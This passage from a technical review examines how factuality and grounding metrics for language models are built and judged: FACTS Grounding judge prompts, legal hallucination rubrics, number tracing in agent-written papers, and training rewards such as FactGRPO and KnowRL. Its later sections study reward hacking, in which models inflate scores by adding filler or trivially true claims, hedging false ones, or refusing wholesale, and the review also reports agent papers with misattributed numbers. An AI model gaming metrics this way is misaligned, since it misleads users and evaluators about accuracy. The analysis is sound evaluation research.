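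A third template starts with the JSON one and then checks each sentence's label with a second prompt. The Span-level template has its own exemption, under which the judge should accept a passage when there is "nothing to verify" in it. The Response-level and Implicit span-level templates have no exemption, and the judge must mark anything it can't verify as inaccurate. A judge that took this literally would fail an otherwise perfect response that ended with "Enjoy your fruit!", because that sentence can't be verified.

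Jacovi and colleagues tested each template with three judge models on 402 responses that people had labelled accurate or inaccurate. For each judge, they chose the template with the highest macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for accurate and inaccurate responses. Macro-F1 prevents a judge from scoring well by passing every response, which matters here because people had labelled most of the responses accurate.

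| Template | Exemption | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | no_rad | 56.0 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| JSON (alt) | no_rad | 55.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| JSON with double-check | no_rad in the first step | 49.5 | 64.9 | 57.6 |
| Span-level | Nothing to verify | 68.9 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Implicit span-level | None | 70.2 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| Response-level | None | 61.9 | 48.8 | 51.5 |

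The JSON prompt template worked best for Gemini and GPT-4o as judges, and the Implicit span-level template worked best for Claude. The original leaderboard therefore gave two of its three judges the no_rad label, which exempts claims that need no grounding. Claude's prompt had no such exemption, although the benchmark's published rule includes one. A response with an unsupported opinion could pass with Gemini and GPT-4o but fail with Claude, and the final score averages all three.

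These results don't show whether the no_rad label helps. The JSON template also requires a reason for each label and an excerpt for each supported or contradicted sentence, and it tells the judge to be very strict. JSON (alt) has the same label without the instruction to be strict, and it scores 3 to 5 points lower with Gemini and GPT-4o, so other parts of the prompt matter.

The errors also point to other causes. An exemption by itself should make a judge more lenient, but GPT-4o was stricter with the JSON template. It wrongly failed 17% of the accurate responses with that template, compared with 1% with the Response-level one. JSON still came out ahead because GPT-4o wrongly passed only 32% of the inaccurate responses with it, compared with 94%. To measure the label's own effect, the researchers would have to delete only the label from the JSON template and rerun the test on responses that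 contain opinions or greetings.

Even with the chosen prompts, pass rates differed quite a bit between the judge models. The published error rates are consistent with 344 accurate and 62 inaccurate responses (406 in total, slightly more than the stated 402). On those responses, GPT-4o would pass 75%, Claude 82% and Gemini 89%, compared with 85% under the human labels.

### The second version

*The FACTS Leaderboard* introduced version 2 of the grounding test in December 2025. Version 2 keeps the old pass rule, which exempts claims that need no grounding. The new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, use a slightly modified prompt, and the final score is the average of their scores.

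That slight change had a large effect on GPT-5. The researchers tested both prompts on 320 responses with human labels, and their published rates imply these counts:

| Judge and prompt | Accurate responses passed (of 252) | Inaccurate responses passed (of 68) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old prompt | 234 | 49 | 88% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 183 | 22 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 210 | 35 | 77% |
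| Human labels | 252 | 0 | 79% |

With the new prompt, GPT-5 catches many more inaccurate responses but also fails 69 accurate ones, up from 18. The researchers preferred the new prompt because it raises GPT-5's macro-F1 from 61.8 to 65.2, although GPT-5 makes more mistakes in total. On average, the two new judges pass about 70% of responses, about 8 points below the human figure. If they are equally strict on the benchmark itself, its scores are too low by a similar amount.

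The change of judges also means that scores from the two versions can't be compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led the original leaderboard with 83.6%, while the best grounding score in the December 2025 results was 74.2%, for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tested models received the same prompts in both versions, but the lower score may not mean that grounding declined. On the 320 test responses, a small change to one judge's prompt moved the pass rate by 24 points. As with the seven templates, the comparison doesn't show whether the judge's treatment of exempt claims contributed to the difference.

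### Material propositions in legal research

Lawyers need authority for the points on which an answer depends, but not for every sentence. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) applied this principle in *Hallucination-Free?* to evaluate GPT-4 and three legal research tools: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They scored the answers to 202 legal questions by hand.

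One rubric for legal answers requires a source only for "material" propositions, meaning non-trivial ones that are relevant to the question. A correct answer is "grounded" if an applicable legal source supports every material proposition, "ungrounded" if a material proposition has no citation, and "misgrounded" if a cited source doesn't support the proposition. For example, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage would make a correct answer misgrounded. The source must also be good law for the question, so a faithful summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction doesn't count as grounded.

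An answer is "incorrect" if it contains any false statement, material or not, so the annotators check more statements for errors than for missing citations. They assess grounding only if the answer is correct. Incorrect and misgrounded answers count as hallucinated, while ungrounded answers and refusals count as incomplete.

The Curie answer would be incorrect, and so hallucinated, because the date in its uncited third sentence is wrong. If the date were right, the answer would be ungrounded, and therefore incomplete, only if her move to Paris is material to a short account of her life. Otherwise, the two citations would be enough. The remark about inspiration would not need a source in either case.

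| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 18% |

These results are from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. The results would look different if a missing citation counted as a hallucination, especially for Ask Practical Law AI, but the size of the difference is unclear because the incomplete category combines missing citations with refusals. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 and 175 for the other two tools, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

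A second annotator agreed with the original label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) on 85.4% of 48 sampled answers, with a kappa of 0.77. This doesn't measure agreement on materiality, because two lawyers could disagree about which propositions are material and still give the same final label, for example because the answer contains a false statement.

The study also offers evidence against scoring only cited sentences. In many instances, Westlaw's tool took a proposition from an overruled or reversed decision without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software generates the statement first and then suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. A test limited to cited sentences would skip these statements, which are more likely than most to be wrong.

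### Claims of absence

A claim that something is missing from a document may be hard to confirm because the checker has to read the whole document. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for such claims in a verification prompt. The paper studies how well language models judge conversations, using pairs of artificial conversations about a reference document. One conversation in each pair contains a deliberate flaw in one reply. A verifier model extracts the factual claims from all the other replies, and the researchers discard the pair if the verifier finds a claim that the document doesn't support.

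The prompt instructs the verifier to ignore conversational filler, hedges and comments about other statements. The verifier should extract a claim of absence, such as "X doesn't mention Z", only if the document directly contradicts it, so it has to check the claim before deciding whether to extract it.

Suppose an answer about a drug trial states that no patients died. If the document reports two deaths, the verifier extracts the claim and marks it as ungrounded. If the document never mentions deaths, the verifier skips the claim, whereas the response would fail under FACTS Grounding's rule. This exemption is risky for medical text because that claim could matter more to a reader than anything else in the answer.

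The rule would distort a percentage score, because claims of absence could count only as failures. It makes more sense for Tang and colleagues' purpose of removing faulty conversations from a dataset. In some of their conversations, the assistant should say that the document doesn't answer the question. Without the exemption, the verifier might reject those conversations even though the assistant behaved as intended.

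In legal research, the whole answer can be that something doesn't exist. Twenty-two of Magesh and colleagues' questions rest on a false premise. One asks for a case showing that people walking past solar panels commit theft if they absorb sunlight meant for the panels. A good answer is that no such case exists. That claim is clearly material, but a verifier that followed *RankJudge*'s rule would probably extract nothing from the answer.

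Both approaches count a claim as an error when a source refutes it. Westlaw's tool stated that the decision in *Reid v. Fargo* doesn't mention an earlier case, *Irvine v. The Hesper*, although the court expressly relied on it. Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination. *RankJudge*'s verifier would also flag it, but only if its reference document included the relevant passage.

### Selecting numbers by their format

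In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) study papers written by AI agents that run their own experiments. Their software selects claims to check by format alone, so no model or person decides which claims need support. It extracts numbers that have a decimal point, percent sign or scientific exponent and at least two significant digits, then tries to trace each one to the result files the agent produced.

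The papers come from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. The benchmark's language-model judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked whether the unsupported numbers in such papers were invented or came from the wrong experiment.

Selecting by format is easy to reproduce, but it makes both kinds of filter error. Human annotators labelled 256 of the extracted numbers and judged that 45 of them, or 18%, were settings or extraction mistakes rather than results. The software also ignores whole numbers, since most are counts, years or labels, so it would miss some of the judge's typical findings. For example, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

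Finding a number somewhere in the files is weak evidence that it is right. In the labelled samples, a simple search for the value accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that annotators couldn't trace to the right result. The software therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching entry in the files:

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The score compares the content words around the claim with the words in the entry's label, line and file path. It rises when the two sets share words and falls when the entry's description is long and general. The software certifies a claim only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different numbers.

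One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, and the software certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the software did not certify the claim. The annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

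Annotators could trace 78 (92%) of the 85 labelled claims that the software certified, but the software certified only about 23% of genuine claims. In the held-out sample, annotators could trace an estimated 57% of the claims it didn't certify, which suggests that about two-thirds of all the claims were traceable. So the 23% is a poor estimate of how many numbers are right, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn against treating uncertified claims as false.

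Of the 53 numerical claims that annotators couldn't trace, 47 used a value that was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. These errors resemble misgrounded legal citations, where the source exists but doesn't support the proposition.

A language model can check more of the claims than the software can, but it also wrongly accepts more. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised about 95% of the traceable claims. It also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the software accepted 7. Of the 129 claims that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 52 passed both checks, and annotators could trace 51 of those.

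The benchmark's judge and the software disagree widely about Anthropic's Opus 5.5, possibly because they check different claims. The judge applies only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each submission, so it concentrates on headline results. Opus failed those criteria 14% of the time, and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 failed them 8% of the time. The software checks every number that fits its format, and it certified only 14% of Opus's claims, compared with 63% of Sol's.

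The software seems to recognise traceable claims equally well for different agents. In the labelled sample, it certified 50% of Sol's traceable claims and 49% of those from all the other agents combined. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus reports its headline numbers correctly but that many of its other numbers are hard to trace. They read 14 of Opus's uncertified claims and found that some were traceable but appeared in sentences with many other figures. Others were values that Opus had calculated while writing and never saved to a file.

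## Can a model raise its score by exploiting the filter?

A model can raise its factuality score without learning anything new, even if nobody intends it to. Developers use these scores as training rewards, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. A model can score higher by adding easy claims that pass the filter, rewording doubtful claims so the filter excludes them, or saying less.

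This table applies each change to the three factual sentences of the Curie answer, with K still set to 4 and a filter that drops hedged statements.

| Change to the answer | S | T | Factual precision | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Add "She was a person", "She was a scientist" and "She did research" | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Change the false sentence to "She may have moved to Paris in 1895" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
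| Delete the false sentence | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Adding the three easy claims raises F1@4 the most, even though it leaves the error in place and gives the reader almost no information. Deleting the false sentence improves the answer, and hedging it at least warns the reader.

### Adding easy claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write biographies in two styles, one uninformative and one that repeated easy facts in different words. They wrote samples in each style, used Mistral 7B Instruct to produce more, and fine-tuned both Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results. The tuned models then wrote in these styles even when given an ordinary request for a biography.

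| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones on FActScore alone. Repetition didn't raise GPT-2's score, probably because a model must know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. SAFE was just as easy to exploit, giving Mistral's uninformative biographies 84.8% and its ordinary ones 61.7%. A verifiability filter wouldn't help much, since a claim like "She was a scientist" is both verifiable and relevant to a biography.

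Easy claims can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then added sentences from the tuned models. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies had higher FActScores than the originals.

Core, their remedy, selects claims after extraction and before verification:

1. The evaluator, or a language model, lists claims that are true of almost any subject in the domain. For biographies, these include "this person exists" and "this person breathes".
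2. A small language model estimates how likely each extracted claim is, given the claims on this list. Each claim c gets the weight −log p(c | h), where h is the listed claim that makes c most likely. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. Claims that follow from the list drop out.
3. Another model checks every pair of claims. If one follows from the other, Core can keep only one of them.
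4. An optimisation program chooses the permitted set with the highest total weight. A minimum share of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences they came from.

The verifier then checks only the chosen claims. For example, an extractor might produce four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. The first claim implies the other three and is the least predictable, so Core keeps only that one. This removes repetition and makes the scoring stricter. If the answer gave the wrong year, the four claims would score 75%, but Core's single claim would score zero.

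With Core, the falsified biographies never scored higher than the originals, but ordinary answers can also lose points. The SAFE score for ordinary answers hardly changed on biographies (61.7% to 61.3%) but fell from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels to show whether the lower medical score was more accurate. A method that favours surprising claims could discard unsurprising medical facts that are important to patients. Core also needs a suitable list for each domain, although the choice of model for comparing pairs of claims seems to matter little.

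Some grounding metrics give credit for text that makes no claim. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that rate how consistent a summary is with its source. They made the fragment "the document discusses" from word pairs common in high-scoring summaries, and also tried a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. On four of the metrics, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected factual errors.

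In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose because the effect was large, adding the fragment "the document discusses" raised the score of a claim about water's "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49. These metrics rate the text without first extracting claims. A verifiability filter would probably remove that fragment, so filtering can prevent some exploits as well as create them.

Prompting GPT-4o-mini to rate the summaries also avoided most of this problem, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases when the source contradicted well-known facts, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

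### Filler claims as a training reward

Training on a factuality score can produce similar answers without anyone writing examples of them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method later researchers call FactGRPO, found that rewarding factual precision alone made answers much shorter. Rewarding detail as well can encourage digressions. In one early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

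Their reward for a correctly formatted answer therefore has three terms:

r = S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ are the weights on detail and overall quality.

Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also means that a fully supported answer scores higher if it is longer. The first term is 0.50 for one supported claim and 0.90 for nine. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than the term's current value, S / (1 + T). If the term is 0.35 for an answer about a little-known person, adding a guess with a 40% chance of being supported raises its expected value. Adding a safe remark about the person's profession raises it much more.

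The code released with the paper sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so the first term dominates. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives the example of a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The first term gave this answer 0.93, the score for 13 supported claims and no unsupported ones. If the model had stopped after saying it didn't know, the term would have given it zero.

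This answer came from a training run that left out the judge's preference, J. The researchers repeated the run with J included, but J made little difference because it added only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. In both runs, answers with more filler claims earned higher rewards.

These results show that filler raises the reward, but they don't show that training with this reward produces more filler. After the second run, 36% of the model's biographies contained filler, compared with 36% to 46% across all the models with long answers. The model averaged 1.1 filler claims per biography (all supported claims minus the relevant ones), compared with 1.4 for the base model. On Alpaca-Fact it averaged 4.4, up from 4.0.

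The reproduction was probably too short to show whether a model can raise its score by exploiting the filter. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly rose, so the model had barely learned to increase it, whether by adding filler or in any other way.

| | Published: before | Published: after | Reproduction: before | Reproduction: after |
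|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision, biographies | 25.9% | 47.1% | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| Factual precision, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| Supported claims per answer, Alpaca-Fact | 30.7 | 36.9 | 20.0 | 18.1 |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that, across six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 points while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. Some of the added claims could be filler. They trained with a faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original, partly to show that the model hadn't just adapted to one scorer. But both versions count any supported claim, so filler would raise both scores. Better evidence against heavy padding is that a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time.

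A separate experiment gives clearer signs of exploitation. Chen, Asai and colleagues (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B using VeriScore as the reward. The share of unsupported claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but so did its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 54.7% to 42.2%. They found that models could earn this reward with irrelevant facts or broad, trivially true statements. They give examples of these habits but do not count them, and their reward apparently had no term for relevance. The experiment therefore shows a risk of using VeriScore alone, but does not test FactGRPO's full reward.

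Crediting only supported claims that are also relevant would remove the incentive to write about garden designers in general. But the relevance judge described earlier often removed relevant claims, so training against it could teach a model to leave out useful detail. Core's basic method wouldn't solve the problem either, because facts about immigration law are neither repetitive nor predictable from "this person exists". Jiang and colleagues add an optional relevance check for this purpose, but it could also remove useful claims.

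Repetition is easier to deal with, because software can merge near-duplicate claims without judging their relevance. VeriScore, for example, counted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" twice because the second copy had "an" instead of "a". *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, reduces the influence of redundant claims on the training reward. It also adjusts the factuality penalty according to how well the answer performs the medical task, so that accuracy alone isn't enough for a high reward.

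### Hedges and vague wording

If a filter drops hedged statements, a model can avoid the penalty for a false claim by adding "may". Claimify drops some hedged statements, and other filters exempt opinions.

Chen, Asai and colleagues instead prompt the extractor to extract the factual association from any statement containing "may be", "might be" or "could be" and list it as a claim. "Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" would count, perhaps as "Aspirin is associated with stomach bleeding". The prompt still excludes opinions, advice and "pure speculation".

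However, the extractor should include a hedged claim only if it can be traced to documentation, general agreement or reputable reports. The extractor receives the question and the answer but no search results, so it has to judge this from memory. It will probably include a correct hedged claim, which then earns credit, and exclude an invented one, such as "Aspirin may turn hair blue", as speculation, so that the invented claim brings no penalty. In the earlier formula, this would make the filter's recall higher for supported claims than for unsupported ones, which raises the score.

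Extracting every hedged claim would remove that bias but create a different problem. "This drug may cause headaches" can be true even if the evidence is too weak to support "This drug causes headaches". A verifier given only the second version would penalise a model for appropriate caution, and training on that score would encourage overconfidence.

No published test seems to have used different extractors to score the same answers before and after hedging their doubtful claims. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which studies how models express uncertainty when answering questions, provides some indirect evidence. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. The published rates imply that about 56% of all the answers were right. Dropping the hedged ones would raise this to about 60% without changing any answers.

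Most wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge, so they stayed in the count. Dropping hedged answers therefore gave only a modest gain for models that nobody had trained to exploit the filter. The gain could be much larger if training taught a model to hedge more of its errors. These results also treat each answer as a whole, but a long answer may hedge only some of its claims. *UNCLE* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to measure how accurately models express uncertainty about each claim in a long answer.

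An evaluation can score hedges separately instead of ignoring them. *LoGU* (2024) reports the accuracy of a model's factual statements alongside the accuracy of its expressions of uncertainty. To check a hedge, the method turns the uncertain claim into a short question and gives it to the same model. The hedge counts as justified only if the model fails to answer correctly. For example, if the model hedges about Curie's birthplace but answers "Warsaw" when asked directly, the hedge counts as unjustified.

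This penalizes unnecessary hedging, but it requires an extra question for each uncertain claim. A lucky guess would make a justified hedge look unjustified. The method could also be risky as a training reward, because a model could make its hedges look justified by getting the short questions wrong.

Vague wording is harder to score fairly because it often makes a claim true. For example, "Curie moved to Paris in the 1890s" is correct, but "Curie moved to Paris in 1895" is false. A model that can't reliably produce the right year should use the vaguer sentence. But if a model can produce it and still writes "the 1890s", the reader gets less information and the model gets the same credit. Factual precision is the same in both cases. Comparing the answers with a list of reference facts that includes the exact year would show that both omit it, but not why.

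### Saying less

FACTS Grounding counts evasive responses as inaccurate, even if they are fully grounded. In the original test, Jacovi and colleagues disqualified a response only if all three judge models agreed that it didn't adequately address the request.

This rule lowered the nine tested models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most and fell from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental.

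The judges missed most evasive answers in a separate test of 450 responses, so the small effect doesn't mean that such answers were rare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the inadequate responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. The paper doesn't say which error rate belongs to which class, but the opposite reading would mean that each judge rejected most adequate responses, which doesn't fit the small drop in scores. Since disqualification requires all three judges to agree, the rule could have caught at most 19% of the inadequate responses in that test, and it would have wrongly disqualified at most about 5% of the adequate ones. Requiring only two judges to agree would catch more evasive answers but also reject more adequate ones.

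Refusing to answer can also raise a score. KnowRL's accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, described earlier, rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the higher figure comes from two correct answers in only 35 attempts. A model with 2% accuracy would get two or more of 35 questions right about 16% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck.

KnowRL's reward encourages refusals. It includes 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If p is the chance of being right, an attempt earns 3p − 1 points on average, more than a refusal only when p is above two-thirds. Under this rule, a model that gets 2% of its attempts right should refuse nearly every question.

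But in the retraining runs for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the same reward led to very different refusal rates. Four runs ended with rates of about 97% to 100%. A fifth, which used a lower learning rate and first trained the model on example answers, kept refusals at about 0.2%.

Refusals are useful if they replace wrong answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues report this for their training method, Binary RAR. It gives a response 1 point if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns the full point. They tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, another set of short factual questions, before and after this training. The table shows each result as a share of all questions.

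| | KnowRL on SimpleQA: before | After | Binary RAR on PopQA: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.8% | 0.4% | 20% | 18% |
| Wrong | 88% | 7% | 71% | 27% |
| Refused | 10% | 93% | 8% | 55% |

The models and questions differ, so the table can't show which method is better. Both models avoided many errors, but Qwen3-8B kept most of its correct answers, while the KnowRL model lost seven of its nine. Losing seven correct answers to avoid about 400 wrong ones could still be worthwhile if wrong answers are harmful.

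Binary RAR also shortened the biographies, from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). The model therefore seems to have left out mostly false or unsupported claims. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell by less than a point. These results depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. With a weaker penalty, the model learned to earn the reward with short, uninformative answers.

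Some of the missing claims may still be in the text in hedged form. After training, the model more often admitted uncertainty in long answers, and the extraction prompt excludes hedged claims that count as speculation. The counts therefore don't distinguish doubtful claims the model deleted from those it hedged. Running the same biographies through a second extractor that includes every hedged claim would help separate the two.

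Another weakness of the Binary RAR reward is that it penalises only contradictions. As described earlier, search results rarely contradict an invented detail about an obscure person, so a response containing one can still receive the full reward. Requiring support for every claim would fix this but would also penalise true statements that the retrieved documents don't mention.

### Which remedies can an evaluator use?

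Some remedies work only during training, so an evaluator who receives a finished model can't use them. Binary RAR's penalty is one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used another when training on pairs of answers. They required the preferred answer to be more accurate than the other but allowed their lengths to differ by only about 10%, so the model couldn't learn simply to write less.

The evaluator can add a recall term to discourage short answers, but F1@K does this by rewarding more supported claims, including filler. In the Curie table, adding three easy claims raises F1@4 from 0.57 to 0.91. A reference list avoids this problem because "She was a person" would match nothing on a sensible list. However, someone has to build a list for every question, and a list can omit a good fact that the answer includes. Reference lists are therefore practical for a fixed benchmark but laborious for ordinary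 conversations.

For those conversations, asking a judge whether the whole answer is useful takes less work than checking the relevance of every claim, and is less likely to remove individual details by mistake. The evaluator should report the usefulness score separately. If the evaluator adds it to factual precision with a small weight, as in FactGRPO's reward, a long list of true but useless claims can outweigh a low usefulness score.
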